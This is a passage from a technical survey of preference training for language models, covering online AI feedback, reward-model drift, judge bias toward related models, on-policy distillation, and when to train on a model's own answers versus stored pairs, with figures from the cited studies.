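The similarity $S$, between 0 and 1, comes from a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. If PairRM gives an answer a 90% chance of winning but $S$ is 0.95, the new estimate is 52%. A second term in the loss keeps the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart, so the policy can still distinguish them.

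With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate after three rounds was 47.5%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary SPPO. Adjusting the judge's estimates alone produced about half of the gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, ordinary SPPO fell from 31.0% in the first round to 29.8% in the third, while the adjusted version rose from 30.0% to 31.5%.

Both the judge and the similarity model come from outside the policy, so these results don't show how well the adjustment would work with self-grading. The adjustment could prevent a model from reinforcing arbitrary preferences between equivalent answers. But similarity is a poor guide to whether a difference matters. If two travel plans differ only in whether they say the Louvre opens on Tuesdays, the similarity model may rate them as almost identical, and the adjustment would remove most of the weight from a correct verdict.

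## Having a stronger model mark the learner's own answers

A stronger judge can correct factual errors that the policy would miss when checking its own answers, such as the wrong closing day for the Louvre. If the policy still writes the answers, the training data also stays close to its current outputs. This seems to avoid both training on stale data and reinforcing the policy's own mistakes. But the judge can become less reliable as the policy changes, and it has its own biases.

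### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues called their version of this arrangement *online AI feedback*. At every training step, the current policy samples two answers, a separate language model chooses between them, and the policy takes one DPO step on that pair. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the method averages the scores, because language models can favour an answer because of its position.

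The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google language model from 2023, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters compared the online policy with one trained by offline DPO on existing human preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the online policy in 64% of cases and the offline policy in 8%, and called the rest ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. On the summaries, the offline policy got sharply worse after about 3,500 training steps, while the online policy kept improving. The online policy wrote longer answers, but raters also scored it higher among answers of similar length.

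People had labelled the offline pairs, so this comparison changed the judge as well as the freshness of the data. Another experiment with the summaries helps separate the two effects. The table shows the online policy's win rate, as scored by Gemini Pro, for judges of different sizes.

| Judge | Against the starting policy | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% | 50% |
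| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

With a judge no larger than the policy, training on fresh answers did worse than training on old human labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving the two policies 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5, respectively. The large advantage in the main experiment depended on the large judge. A small judge was still useful on the helpfulness task, where PaLM 2-S beat offline DPO 59% of the time when trained on verdicts from PaLM 2-XS, compared with 89% when trained on verdicts from PaLM 2-L.

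Better fine-tuning examples could provide some of what a strong judge contributes. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that the gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from using a stronger model to judge, such as GPT-4, than to write the fine-tuning examples, such as GPT-3.5. Plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing feedback methods.

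PaLM 2 is now outdated, but developers still have stronger models mark a learner's answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 assesses them, using up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning each time. Training directly on Opus's scores sets the study's upper limit on performance, but is too expensive for ordinary use. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples to produce a visible change in behaviour. The 2026 method therefore also uses Haiku as the everyday judge, and improves its judging with a limited number of written comments from Opus.

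### How a fixed judge falls behind

Guo and colleagues also tried online DPO with a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of its matchups against the policy trained with PaLM 2-L's judgments. They suspected that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's answers changed, though it may have been less accurate than PaLM 2-L from the start.

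Suppose people prefer longer Paris itineraries up to about 300 words, and shorter ones beyond that. The starting policy writes between 100 and 250 words, so the longer answer usually wins, and a reward model that adds points for every word fits the comparisons well. Trained on this reward model, the policy learns to write 600 words. Its score keeps rising, although readers now like its answers less. More comparisons of the starting policy's answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because none would include an itinerary over 300 words.

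Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the general case. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters of the reward model that best fits human preferences on the starting policy's answers, given unlimited data, and let $\theta^*$ be the best parameters for the answers of the policy $\pi_i$ at step $i$. If $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}$ is the reward model's loss on that later policy's answers, then

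$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first step. The inequality matters because a reward model can only approximate human preferences, and the best approximation depends on which answers it has to score. A model flexible enough to represent the peak at 300 words could in principle learn it from data that included a few long itineraries.

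Ackermann and colleagues propose retraining the reward model at intervals on the same comparisons, with more weight on those that resemble the policy's current answers. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, the weight of a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

Reweighting needs no new answers or labels, and on summaries and general instructions it produced better policies than standard RLHF or DPO. But the bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the earlier example, where the policy comes to write itineraries 30 times as often, a pair of itineraries gets a weight of about 900. This shifts the reward model's training toward the right comparisons, but the dataset still has only about four of them.

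Judging can also get harder as the policy improves. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that better policies produce answers of more similar quality, which are harder to rank, and proposes updating the judge along with the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model after each round, partly on pairs that compare the policy's answers from before and after the round. Mixing these pairs with older ones labelled by the original reward model worked better than using them alone, perhaps because the older pairs keep the reward model from forgetting what it had learned. But retraining helps only if the new labels are right, and labels that come from the policy or from the judge's earlier verdicts can bring back the problems of self-grading.

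### Measuring a judge on the policy's own answers

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of answers from other models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a score predicts how useful the reward model is. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

In the first experiment, Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 113 reward models each picked the best. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices. In the second, 17 reward models were used to train the same Tülu model, the policy, with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tasks started at 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 could all raise it to about 60, as long as they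 matched the policy.

Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly at training the Tülu policy, although both come from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

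Since the same Tülu model wrote the 16 candidates and served as the starting policy, a mismatched reward model could apparently rank the policy's early answers but not guide it through training. This may be because PPO can move much further from the original policy than best-of-16 selection, whose KL divergence from that policy is at most $\ln 16-15/16$, or about 1.8. Malik and colleagues measured the policies' performance on the nine tasks, not how accurately the reward models scored the policies' changing answers, so their results can't confirm that the reward models became less accurate during training.

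A judge that is more accurate on fixed pairs can still produce a worse policy when used for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of short stories to reason before giving a verdict and others to give it immediately. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the reference. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, online DPO produced a better peak policy with the judge that answered immediately.

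With 4-billion-parameter models, training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy on fixed pairs from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy then trained with this judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the step-460 version about 85% of the time. A policy trained with the original reasoning judge was at 542 by the same step. The policy whose judge answered immediately peaked at 961. Larger judges that answered immediately helped further, even when they were bigger than the policy.

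The reference judge also answered immediately and was trained by the same method as the winning judges, so it may have shared their preferences. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure the judges' accuracy on individual new stories, so the results show that fixed accuracy is a poor guide but don't fully explain why.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did make this measurement, using an answer key to mark the 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote over 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the judge was slightly too strict and the policy didn't learn to exploit it. A fixed judge therefore doesn't always fail quickly. However, these questions had definite answers, and 100 steps is short compared with the 400 to 600 that Shafayat and colleagues saw before majority voting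 collapsed. Even this judge had limited influence on the policy, because in 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all right or all wrong, which left nothing to rank.

### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge related to the learner can be biased, though one from another lineage can also be a poor guide. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as the extra credit a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. The paper counts two models as related if they are the same model, if one learned from the other, or if they belong to the same family.

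In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. They repeated this with Qwen-2.5-14B in place of Mistral-7B. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student over the other's 60% of the time. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges. Each teacher's 60% rating of its own student is a fifth above that average, so the leakage score is 20%.

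The average scores over two benchmarks were:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had little bias towards their own students, or they may have preferred similar answers. The score would miss a shared preference because it measures only how much two judges disagree. In further tests, leakage grew with the share of training data from the related model and was stronger on subjective questions and in smaller students.

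Li and colleagues studied judges that evaluate finished models. If the same bias occurs during online AI feedback, the policy gradually adopts the judge's style, and a related model used for the final evaluation will also favor that style. Guo and colleagues' automatic evaluator, Gemini Pro, came from the same company as their PaLM 2 judge, so their human ratings are stronger evidence that online feedback improved the answers.

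### Scoring every token

A verdict on two answers doesn't identify which words were good or bad. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy writes an answer and the teacher gives a probability for every token in it. According to Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all report using some form of it. The usual objective is to minimise

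$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\Big]$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the *prefix*, the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the tokens that the policy would choose. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the tokens that the teacher would choose.

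Suppose the policy has written "The Louvre is closed on". Its probabilities for the next word, and the teacher's, might be:

| Next word | Policy | Teacher | Score, $\log(q/\pi_\theta)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | 60% | 4% | −2.7 |
| Tuesday | 30% | 95% | +1.2 |
| Sunday | 10% | 1% | −2.3 |

The reverse KL at this position is the negative of the average score, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is about 1.5 here. Many implementations save computation by using only the score of the word the policy sampled. If the policy sampled "Monday", the update makes "Monday" less likely. The probabilities of the words before it hardly change if the teacher assigns them the same probabilities as the policy does.

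Ideally, a token should also get credit or blame for what it leads to. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, explain why most implementations leave this out. If each update includes the scores of all later tokens instead of only the immediate score, the worst-case bound on its variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length rather than the square. Doubling the length then multiplies the bound by 16 instead of 4. Using only the immediate score takes less compute and is more stable, but a token that starts a long digression isn't penalised for the digression.

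### When the teacher follows the policy into a mistake

The teacher has to continue whatever the policy has written, including text that the teacher would never have produced. Fu and colleagues found that this can make the teacher's scores meaningless. In one of their examples, the policy got stuck repeating itself. After several repetitions, another one is the most likely continuation, so the teacher also gave the repeated tokens a high probability, and each token scored well although the answer had become useless.

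The two models may also split the same text into different tokens. If the policy writes a marker as three tokens and the teacher would have used three different ones, the teacher gives the policy's first token a low probability even though the text is identical.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. The simple method raised the policy's average score on five tests from 28.2 to 36.4, still far below the teacher's 56.0. Ignoring problematic special tokens raised it further to 40.7. Their main proposal, which compares the two models' probabilities over several of the teacher's likeliest tokens, reached 41.7 without that correction. Fixing the token mismatch alone therefore gave most of the improvement over the simple method. The 4.3-point gain from that fix is also uncertain, because 3.3 of those points come from solving five more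 problems on the 30-question AIME 2024.

A mismatch between the tokens that the teacher and the policy use to end an answer can be especially damaging. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a teacher from another lineage, JustRL-1.5B. In one batch, the policy's end token got a score of −22.5, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about six billion times lower than the policy did. The update makes the policy less likely to stop there, but it barely raises the probability of the teacher's end token, because the policy almost never produces that token. The policy then continues past the natural end of its answer and starts repeating itself. On this repeated text, the teacher's probabilities are close to the policy's again, which Zhang and colleagues call *spurious agreement*.

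One bad score also affects other tokens, since all positions share the same parameters. In one batch, the end token accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 selected tokens had on each other. During training, only about half of the sampled tokens had their probabilities move in the direction of their own scores. Switching to forward KL where the policy gave little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in code.

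### Why the strongest teacher can teach least

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of four teachers: the standard 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and a version of each with additional reinforcement learning. The larger model with additional reinforcement learning was the best at mathematics but the worst teacher, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The smaller model with additional reinforcement learning produced the best student.

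To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured how well the teacher's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They averaged $\log(q/\pi_\theta)$ over each answer's tokens, then subtracted the mean for wrong answers from the mean for right ones. If right answers average −0.30 and wrong ones −0.20, the difference is −0.10, and training penalises right answers more. The difference stayed negative for the strongest teacher, but for the most successful one it started negative and later became positive.

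The policy can also improve its average score by changing the length of its answers. For example, a 500-token wrong answer with a total score of −100 averages −0.2 per token. Adding 1,500 filler tokens with scores near zero raises the average to −0.05. In other runs, the policy learned to write an opening that the teacher scored highly and then stop before attempting the problem. In both cases, scores rose while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme token scores prevented this.

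A larger teacher can work. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports its largest gain, 22.8 percentage points, from teaching mathematics to Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter version that had undergone reinforcement learning. A similar pairing failed for Wang and colleagues, but they started from the base model, which had not been post-trained. The training data and loss calculation also differed, so the starting policy may not fully explain the different results.

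Even in that successful run, the policy closed only 47.5% of the accuracy gap to its teacher. With four other larger teachers, it closed between 13% and 20%. Zhao and colleagues also made two teachers by giving the policy itself more reinforcement learning, and with these it closed 77% and 71% of the gap. After 200 updates, the distillation loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% with these teachers and 25.1% with the larger ones, probably because a teacher trained from the policy differs from it only slightly. But such a teacher is the same size as the policy and already has the skill, so a developer could use the teacher instead. Distilling from such teachers makes more sense for combining several specialists into one model, which is one of the industrial uses listed in Zhang's survey.

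### What passes from teacher to policy

A policy can also learn a teacher's undesirable behavior. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions, using vision-language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On chart questions, the teacher almost always finished its solutions, and the two methods gave similar results. On geometry problems, the teacher reached its 1,536-token limit before finishing 22% of the time.

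With 900 geometry problems, the fine-tuned policy finished 76% of its answers and got 48.1% of all problems right. The distilled policy finished 63% and got 40.2% right. Differences in which problems each policy finished accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point gap in accuracy. When Yang and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to the fine-tuned policy, its completion rate fell from 76% to 62%, roughly the original model's rate.

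Yang and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers, so the fine-tuning data contained no unfinished ones. On-policy distillation has no such filter, so the policy learns from whatever the teacher would do next, including continuing indefinitely. The failures were concentrated in the problems that the teacher hadn't finished. On those, the distilled policy completed only 20% of its answers, compared with 45% for the fine-tuned policy. Those problems may also be harder, but difficulty alone wouldn't explain the gap between two policies on the same problems.

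Skills and facts also transfer differently. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated the two using artificial arithmetic. Each "fact" was a random table assigning an output digit to every pair of input digits, so the policy could not work out an entry by reasoning. The "skill" was combining results from separate branches of a calculation. The policy started out knowing 20 tables and how to calculate in a simple chain.

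After on-policy distillation from a teacher with the new skill, policies solved an average of 79.1% of calculations with branching structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% in a control group. After distillation from a teacher that knew five more tables, they correctly answered only 13.1% of questions about those tables. On real tasks, the same method improved competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

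The direction of the KL divergence seems responsible, because forward KL restored much of the factual learning. The Louvre example shows how this can happen. Under reverse KL, the upward push on a word's raw score is $\pi_\theta\,(\log(q/\pi_\theta)+D)$, where $D$ is the divergence at that position. Under forward KL, it is $q-\pi_\theta$. When the policy gives "Tuesday" a probability of 30%, the pushes are similar, at 0.80 for reverse KL and 0.65 for forward KL. When the policy gives "Tuesday" only 0.001% and "Monday" nearly all the rest, they are about 0.00014 and 0.95. Reverse KL therefore works well for choosing among answers that already have a reasonable probability, but very slowly for a fact whose probability is close to zero. DPO on stored pairs doesn't have this weakness, since its initial weight on a pair is one half however unlikely the chosen answer is.

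Tang and Yang's result also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' claim that on-policy distillation makes existing abilities easier to use without adding new ones. They found that the original model nearly caught up with the distilled ones when each could make up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. A skill that is merely rare in a pretrained model may behave differently from one that Tang and Yang deliberately left out.

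### When the teacher's probabilities are unavailable

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Proprietary services often return only finished text, or probabilities for a few likely tokens in their own output, so developers tend to use open-weight teachers or their own models.

A service that returns only text can still compare whole answers, as in online AI feedback, or write comments for a cheaper judge, as Opus does for Haiku. Zhang's survey also describes methods in which a judge checks the answer against a written rubric, and methods that train a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the policy's. The policy gets a reward when the discriminator mistakes its answer for the teacher's. This last method needs only samples of the teacher's text, but the discriminator has to keep learning as the policy changes. The discriminator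 can also rely on bullet points or length instead of content, much as DPO can when a stronger model writes all the chosen answers.

Another substitute is to give a copy of the policy extra information, such as a correct answer or a worked solution, and use that copy as the teacher. The developer can then read every token probability, even if the extra information came from a proprietary model as plain text. A copy given the museum's opening hours would assign "Tuesday" a high probability, and the policy would learn from that probability without seeing the hours itself. Tang and Yang cite earlier work in which policies learned facts this way, so their negative result may not apply to every form of on-policy distillation.

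## Choosing, switching and mixing data by the strength of the starting model

The best way to write and judge answers for a particular policy seems to depend on how good the policy's own answers already are. The most direct evidence comes from *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained several policies for two rounds and tried every order of fixed and fresh data.

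### Four orders of training

The three main policies started from very different points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned from human preferences. Zephyr-7B was a version of Mistral-7B with only supervised fine-tuning, and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, had only a short fine-tuning on dialogues. In each round, a policy made one pass of DPO over the UltraFeedback prompts, training either on the stored pairs or on two answers per prompt that it had written just before the round. PairRM, the small outside judge from the SPPO experiments, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

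| Round one | Round two | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| – | – | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Fixed | – | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| Own | – | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Fixed | Own | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| Own | Fixed | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| Own | Own | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

Llama did best when trained on its own answers in both rounds. In round one, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the fixed pairs as from its own answers, but after that round its own answers added 12.5 points and another pass over the fixed pairs added only 3.0. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own answers and hardly improved on the fixed pairs. With 805 test questions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the changes in Phi-2 could easily be chance, but the results for Zephyr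 are too large for that.

The same outside judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so the weaker models' trouble didn't come from grading their own answers. But a policy may learn very little even from a correct verdict. Suppose a weak policy writes two itineraries that each include a museum on a day it is closed, the Louvre on a Tuesday in one and the Musée d'Orsay on a Monday in the other. A perfect judge can only choose the less bad of the two. Better or more varied answers might solve this problem, but a better judge wouldn't. PairRM may also have made more mistakes on a weak policy's pairs, because the answers in them tend to be alike.

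Sun and colleagues tested what the fixed UltraFeedback pairs offered Zephyr by training it instead on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote two for each prompt. A randomly picked Llama answer beat UltraFeedback's preferred answer in 59% of length-corrected comparisons. But in the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own answers and 12.7 for the UltraFeedback pairs. After Zephyr had trained for a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's answers added 8.6 points.

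Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy first needs varied data to learn what the judge prefers (the *preference injection stage*), then good answers to refine what it has learned (the *preference fine-tuning stage*). They measure variety by the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers in a pair. This could equally measure contrast, since an UltraFeedback pair usually contains answers from two different models, while both of Llama's answers came from the same model. The round-one result therefore also fits the finding by Geng and colleagues that a clear difference within a pair matters more than the quality of the chosen answer. In round two, the UltraFeedback pairs were also at a disadvantage because Zephyr had already trained on them.

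### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a policy is in:

1. Take 2,000 prompts that have two stored answers each.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to every prompt.
3. Have the judge compare each new answer with each stored one, which makes four comparisons per prompt and 8,000 in all.
4. If the policy's answers win more than half, train on the policy's own answers. Otherwise, train on the stored pairs.

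The test takes an estimated 3.2% as much computation as one training pass. At the start, Llama's answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The formula printed with these scores gives the share lost, but the numbers only make sense as the share won.) After a round of training on the fixed pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66% and its own answers became the better training data, as the test predicts.

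The test comes from a theoretical comparison with an ideal model, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the judge's reward. The better source is the one that ranks pairs of answers more like this model does. This ranking can't be computed for the source of the stored answers, because its probabilities are unknown. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other's. Under that assumption, the better source is the one whose answers the judge prefers. The assumption held in 84% to 97% of cases for the policies.

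In practice this makes the test a comparison of quality, although the first stage supposedly depends on variety. Applied to two outside sources, the same reasoning would favor Llama's answers over UltraFeedback's for Zephyr's first round because they were better, but that choice would have lowered Zephyr's score by about seven points. The test also failed once in the main experiment. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, but the fixed pairs still helped it more (8.5 points against 5.5). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which GPT-4 preferred to the stored ones only 46% of the time. In that case the test failed because PairRM and GPT-4 disagreed.

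Results with other models mostly fit the theory. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B lost most comparisons at every stage, and both did better with fixed pairs. But Pythia got worse in the first round whether it trained on fixed pairs or its own answers, and its win rate never reached 3%. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, which uses a different loss, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in a round on its own answers, even though those answers had won the comparison. Winning the comparison therefore doesn't guarantee that the next round will be stable.

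### How much depends on choosing the pairs

Sun and colleagues sampled only two answers per prompt, which may have put the weaker policies at a disadvantage. If both answers are about equally good, the pair contains little information. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt and scored them with an outside reward model. They built 21 training sets from the same answers by pairing answers from different positions in the range of scores, such as the best answer with an average one.

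Depending on which pairs were chosen, the length-corrected win rate ranged from 7.6% to 19.6% for Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning, which is practically the same starting point as Zephyr's, and from 25.4% to 48.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pairs with nearly equal scores did badly. Pairing the highest and lowest of 200 samples wasn't best either, and Llama did worse that way as the number of samples grew. The best rejected answers scored about two standard deviations below the average, and CROCO later used this as its rule. Taking the worst of five random samples approximates this rule with little computation.

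Xiao and colleagues found that none of the 21 datasets lowered the score of any of the four starting models. So a model without preference training can learn from its own answers if it samples enough of them and an outside judge picks clearly contrasting pairs. Mistral's best result, 19.6%, is close to the 20.8% that Zephyr reached with fixed pairs, though the two studies used different judges. Small models can benefit too. In CROCO, Zhang and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter aya model did better in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers.

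Whether a policy counts as weak here therefore depends on how often it writes answers worth reinforcing and whether the judge can find them, not just on its size.

### Giving stored pairs different weights

Developers without the budget for new answers can try reweighting the stored ones. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. If the policy repeatedly sampled pairs of answers and kept only those in the dataset, each stored pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Multiplying each pair's loss by this product gives the same weighting without the sampling.

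The probability of a long answer is far too small to use directly. WPO therefore averages over tokens and gives each answer the weight

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples itself, so the policy's own answers get weights of about 1. In the earlier example, the policy continued "The Louvre is closed on" with Monday (60%), Tuesday (30%) or Sunday (10%). The denominator is $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$, which gives "Monday" a factor of 1.30 and "Tuesday" one of 0.65. The example also shows a drawback, because the method trusts what the policy already finds likely, and here the policy is wrong.

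Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. On the stored UltraFeedback pairs, weighting raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral-7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. New data helped much more. When the researchers sampled five answers from each policy, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score them all, ordinary DPO on this mixture reached 37.9% and 44.2%. Some of that gain may reflect GPT-4 Turbo's scoring preferences, because AlpacaEval also uses it as the judge.

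The results again depended on the starting model. Mistral did slightly better when all pairs came from other models than when it trained on its own answers, while Llama did better with its own. Both did best with the mixture. There is also some theoretical support for mixing, from the two-round hybrid sampler described earlier.

In a further experiment, weighting pairs by the rejected answer alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen answer alone usually did worse than ordinary DPO. So the rejected answers seem to be the ones that should resemble the policy's own, which fits the squeezing effect described earlier. For a weak policy, this suggests pairing a better outside answer with one of the policy's own mistakes, as long as a judge decides which answer is preferred, regardless of source.

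Math accuracy, which instruction-following scores do not measure, fell after WPO on the mixture. On GSM8K, Mistral dropped from 38.9% before preference training to about 31%, and Llama dropped from 75.8% to 66.7%. With ordinary DPO on the same data, Llama scored 75.1%.

### Letting a stronger model start the answer

A mixture can also combine text from two models within one answer. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first compared training on a policy's own answers with training on answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger open model. Each model produced five answers per prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst of the five, so both answers in a pair came from the same model. Mistral-7B, which had no earlier preference training, did much better when trained on Qwen's answers than on its own. Training on Qwen's answers also raised the win rates of two instruction-tuned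 models, but slightly less than training on their own answers did.

In the proposed blend, Qwen generates the first two to eight tokens and the policy generates the rest. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates after DPO.

| Writer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 22.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 65.8% |
| The policy | 48.1% | 68.4% |
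| Qwen's opening, continued by the policy | 50.6% | 71.9% |

A few words can help because the opening often determines what kind of answer follows. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for an answer's first 100 tokens and the reward for the whole answer, though some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which raises the figure. For Gemma, the average reward was 0.147 for its own answers, 0.151 for Qwen's and 0.150 for the blend. The WPO weight was 0.54 for Qwen's answers, 0.90 for the blend and 0.91 for Gemma's own. The blend therefore got most of the gain in reward while remaining almost as typical of Gemma as Gemma's own answers. Openings longer than about ten tokens added little reward and made the answers less typical.

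The blend also worked with other sources. Answers by Athene-70B, another large open model, brought Gemma to only 57.2%, but continuing Athene's openings brought it to 70.1%. Wang and colleagues tuned the opening length and lowered the sampling temperature for the blend, so the comparison with the policy's own answers isn't entirely fair.

An opening can also lead the policy to give the wrong kind of answer. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for a specific event and the policy declines. Given the opening "A few years ago", the policy describes an event in detail and gets a higher reward, though the reward doesn't show that the event happened. On an unsafe request, a helpful-sounding opening could turn a proper refusal into compliance, and neither UltraFeedback nor the two benchmarks test for that.

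Sun et al., Zhou et al. and Wang et al. agree partly because they used the same two models. In all three studies, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B did better when trained on outside answers, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better when trained on its own. The pattern is consistent for those two models, but it is weaker evidence for a general rule about model strength than three fully independent studies would provide.

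### Fine-tuning before the first preference pair

If the policy would hardly ever write the outside answers, a developer can first make them more likely. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) studied this in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, using answers left over from a teacher model's reinforcement learning. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base, had written 16 solutions at a time to 12,000 maths problems, and a program had marked each right or wrong. The team used this archive to train five small student models.

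DPO on correct and incorrect solutions worked well for three of the student models. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, which ended at 4.3% on MATH-500, about where it had started. Fine-tuning Gemma on correct solutions to the easiest problems before running DPO raised its score to 17.1%. The same warm start helped LFM2.5-1.2B, another small model, but changed the other three students' scores by at most three points in either direction.

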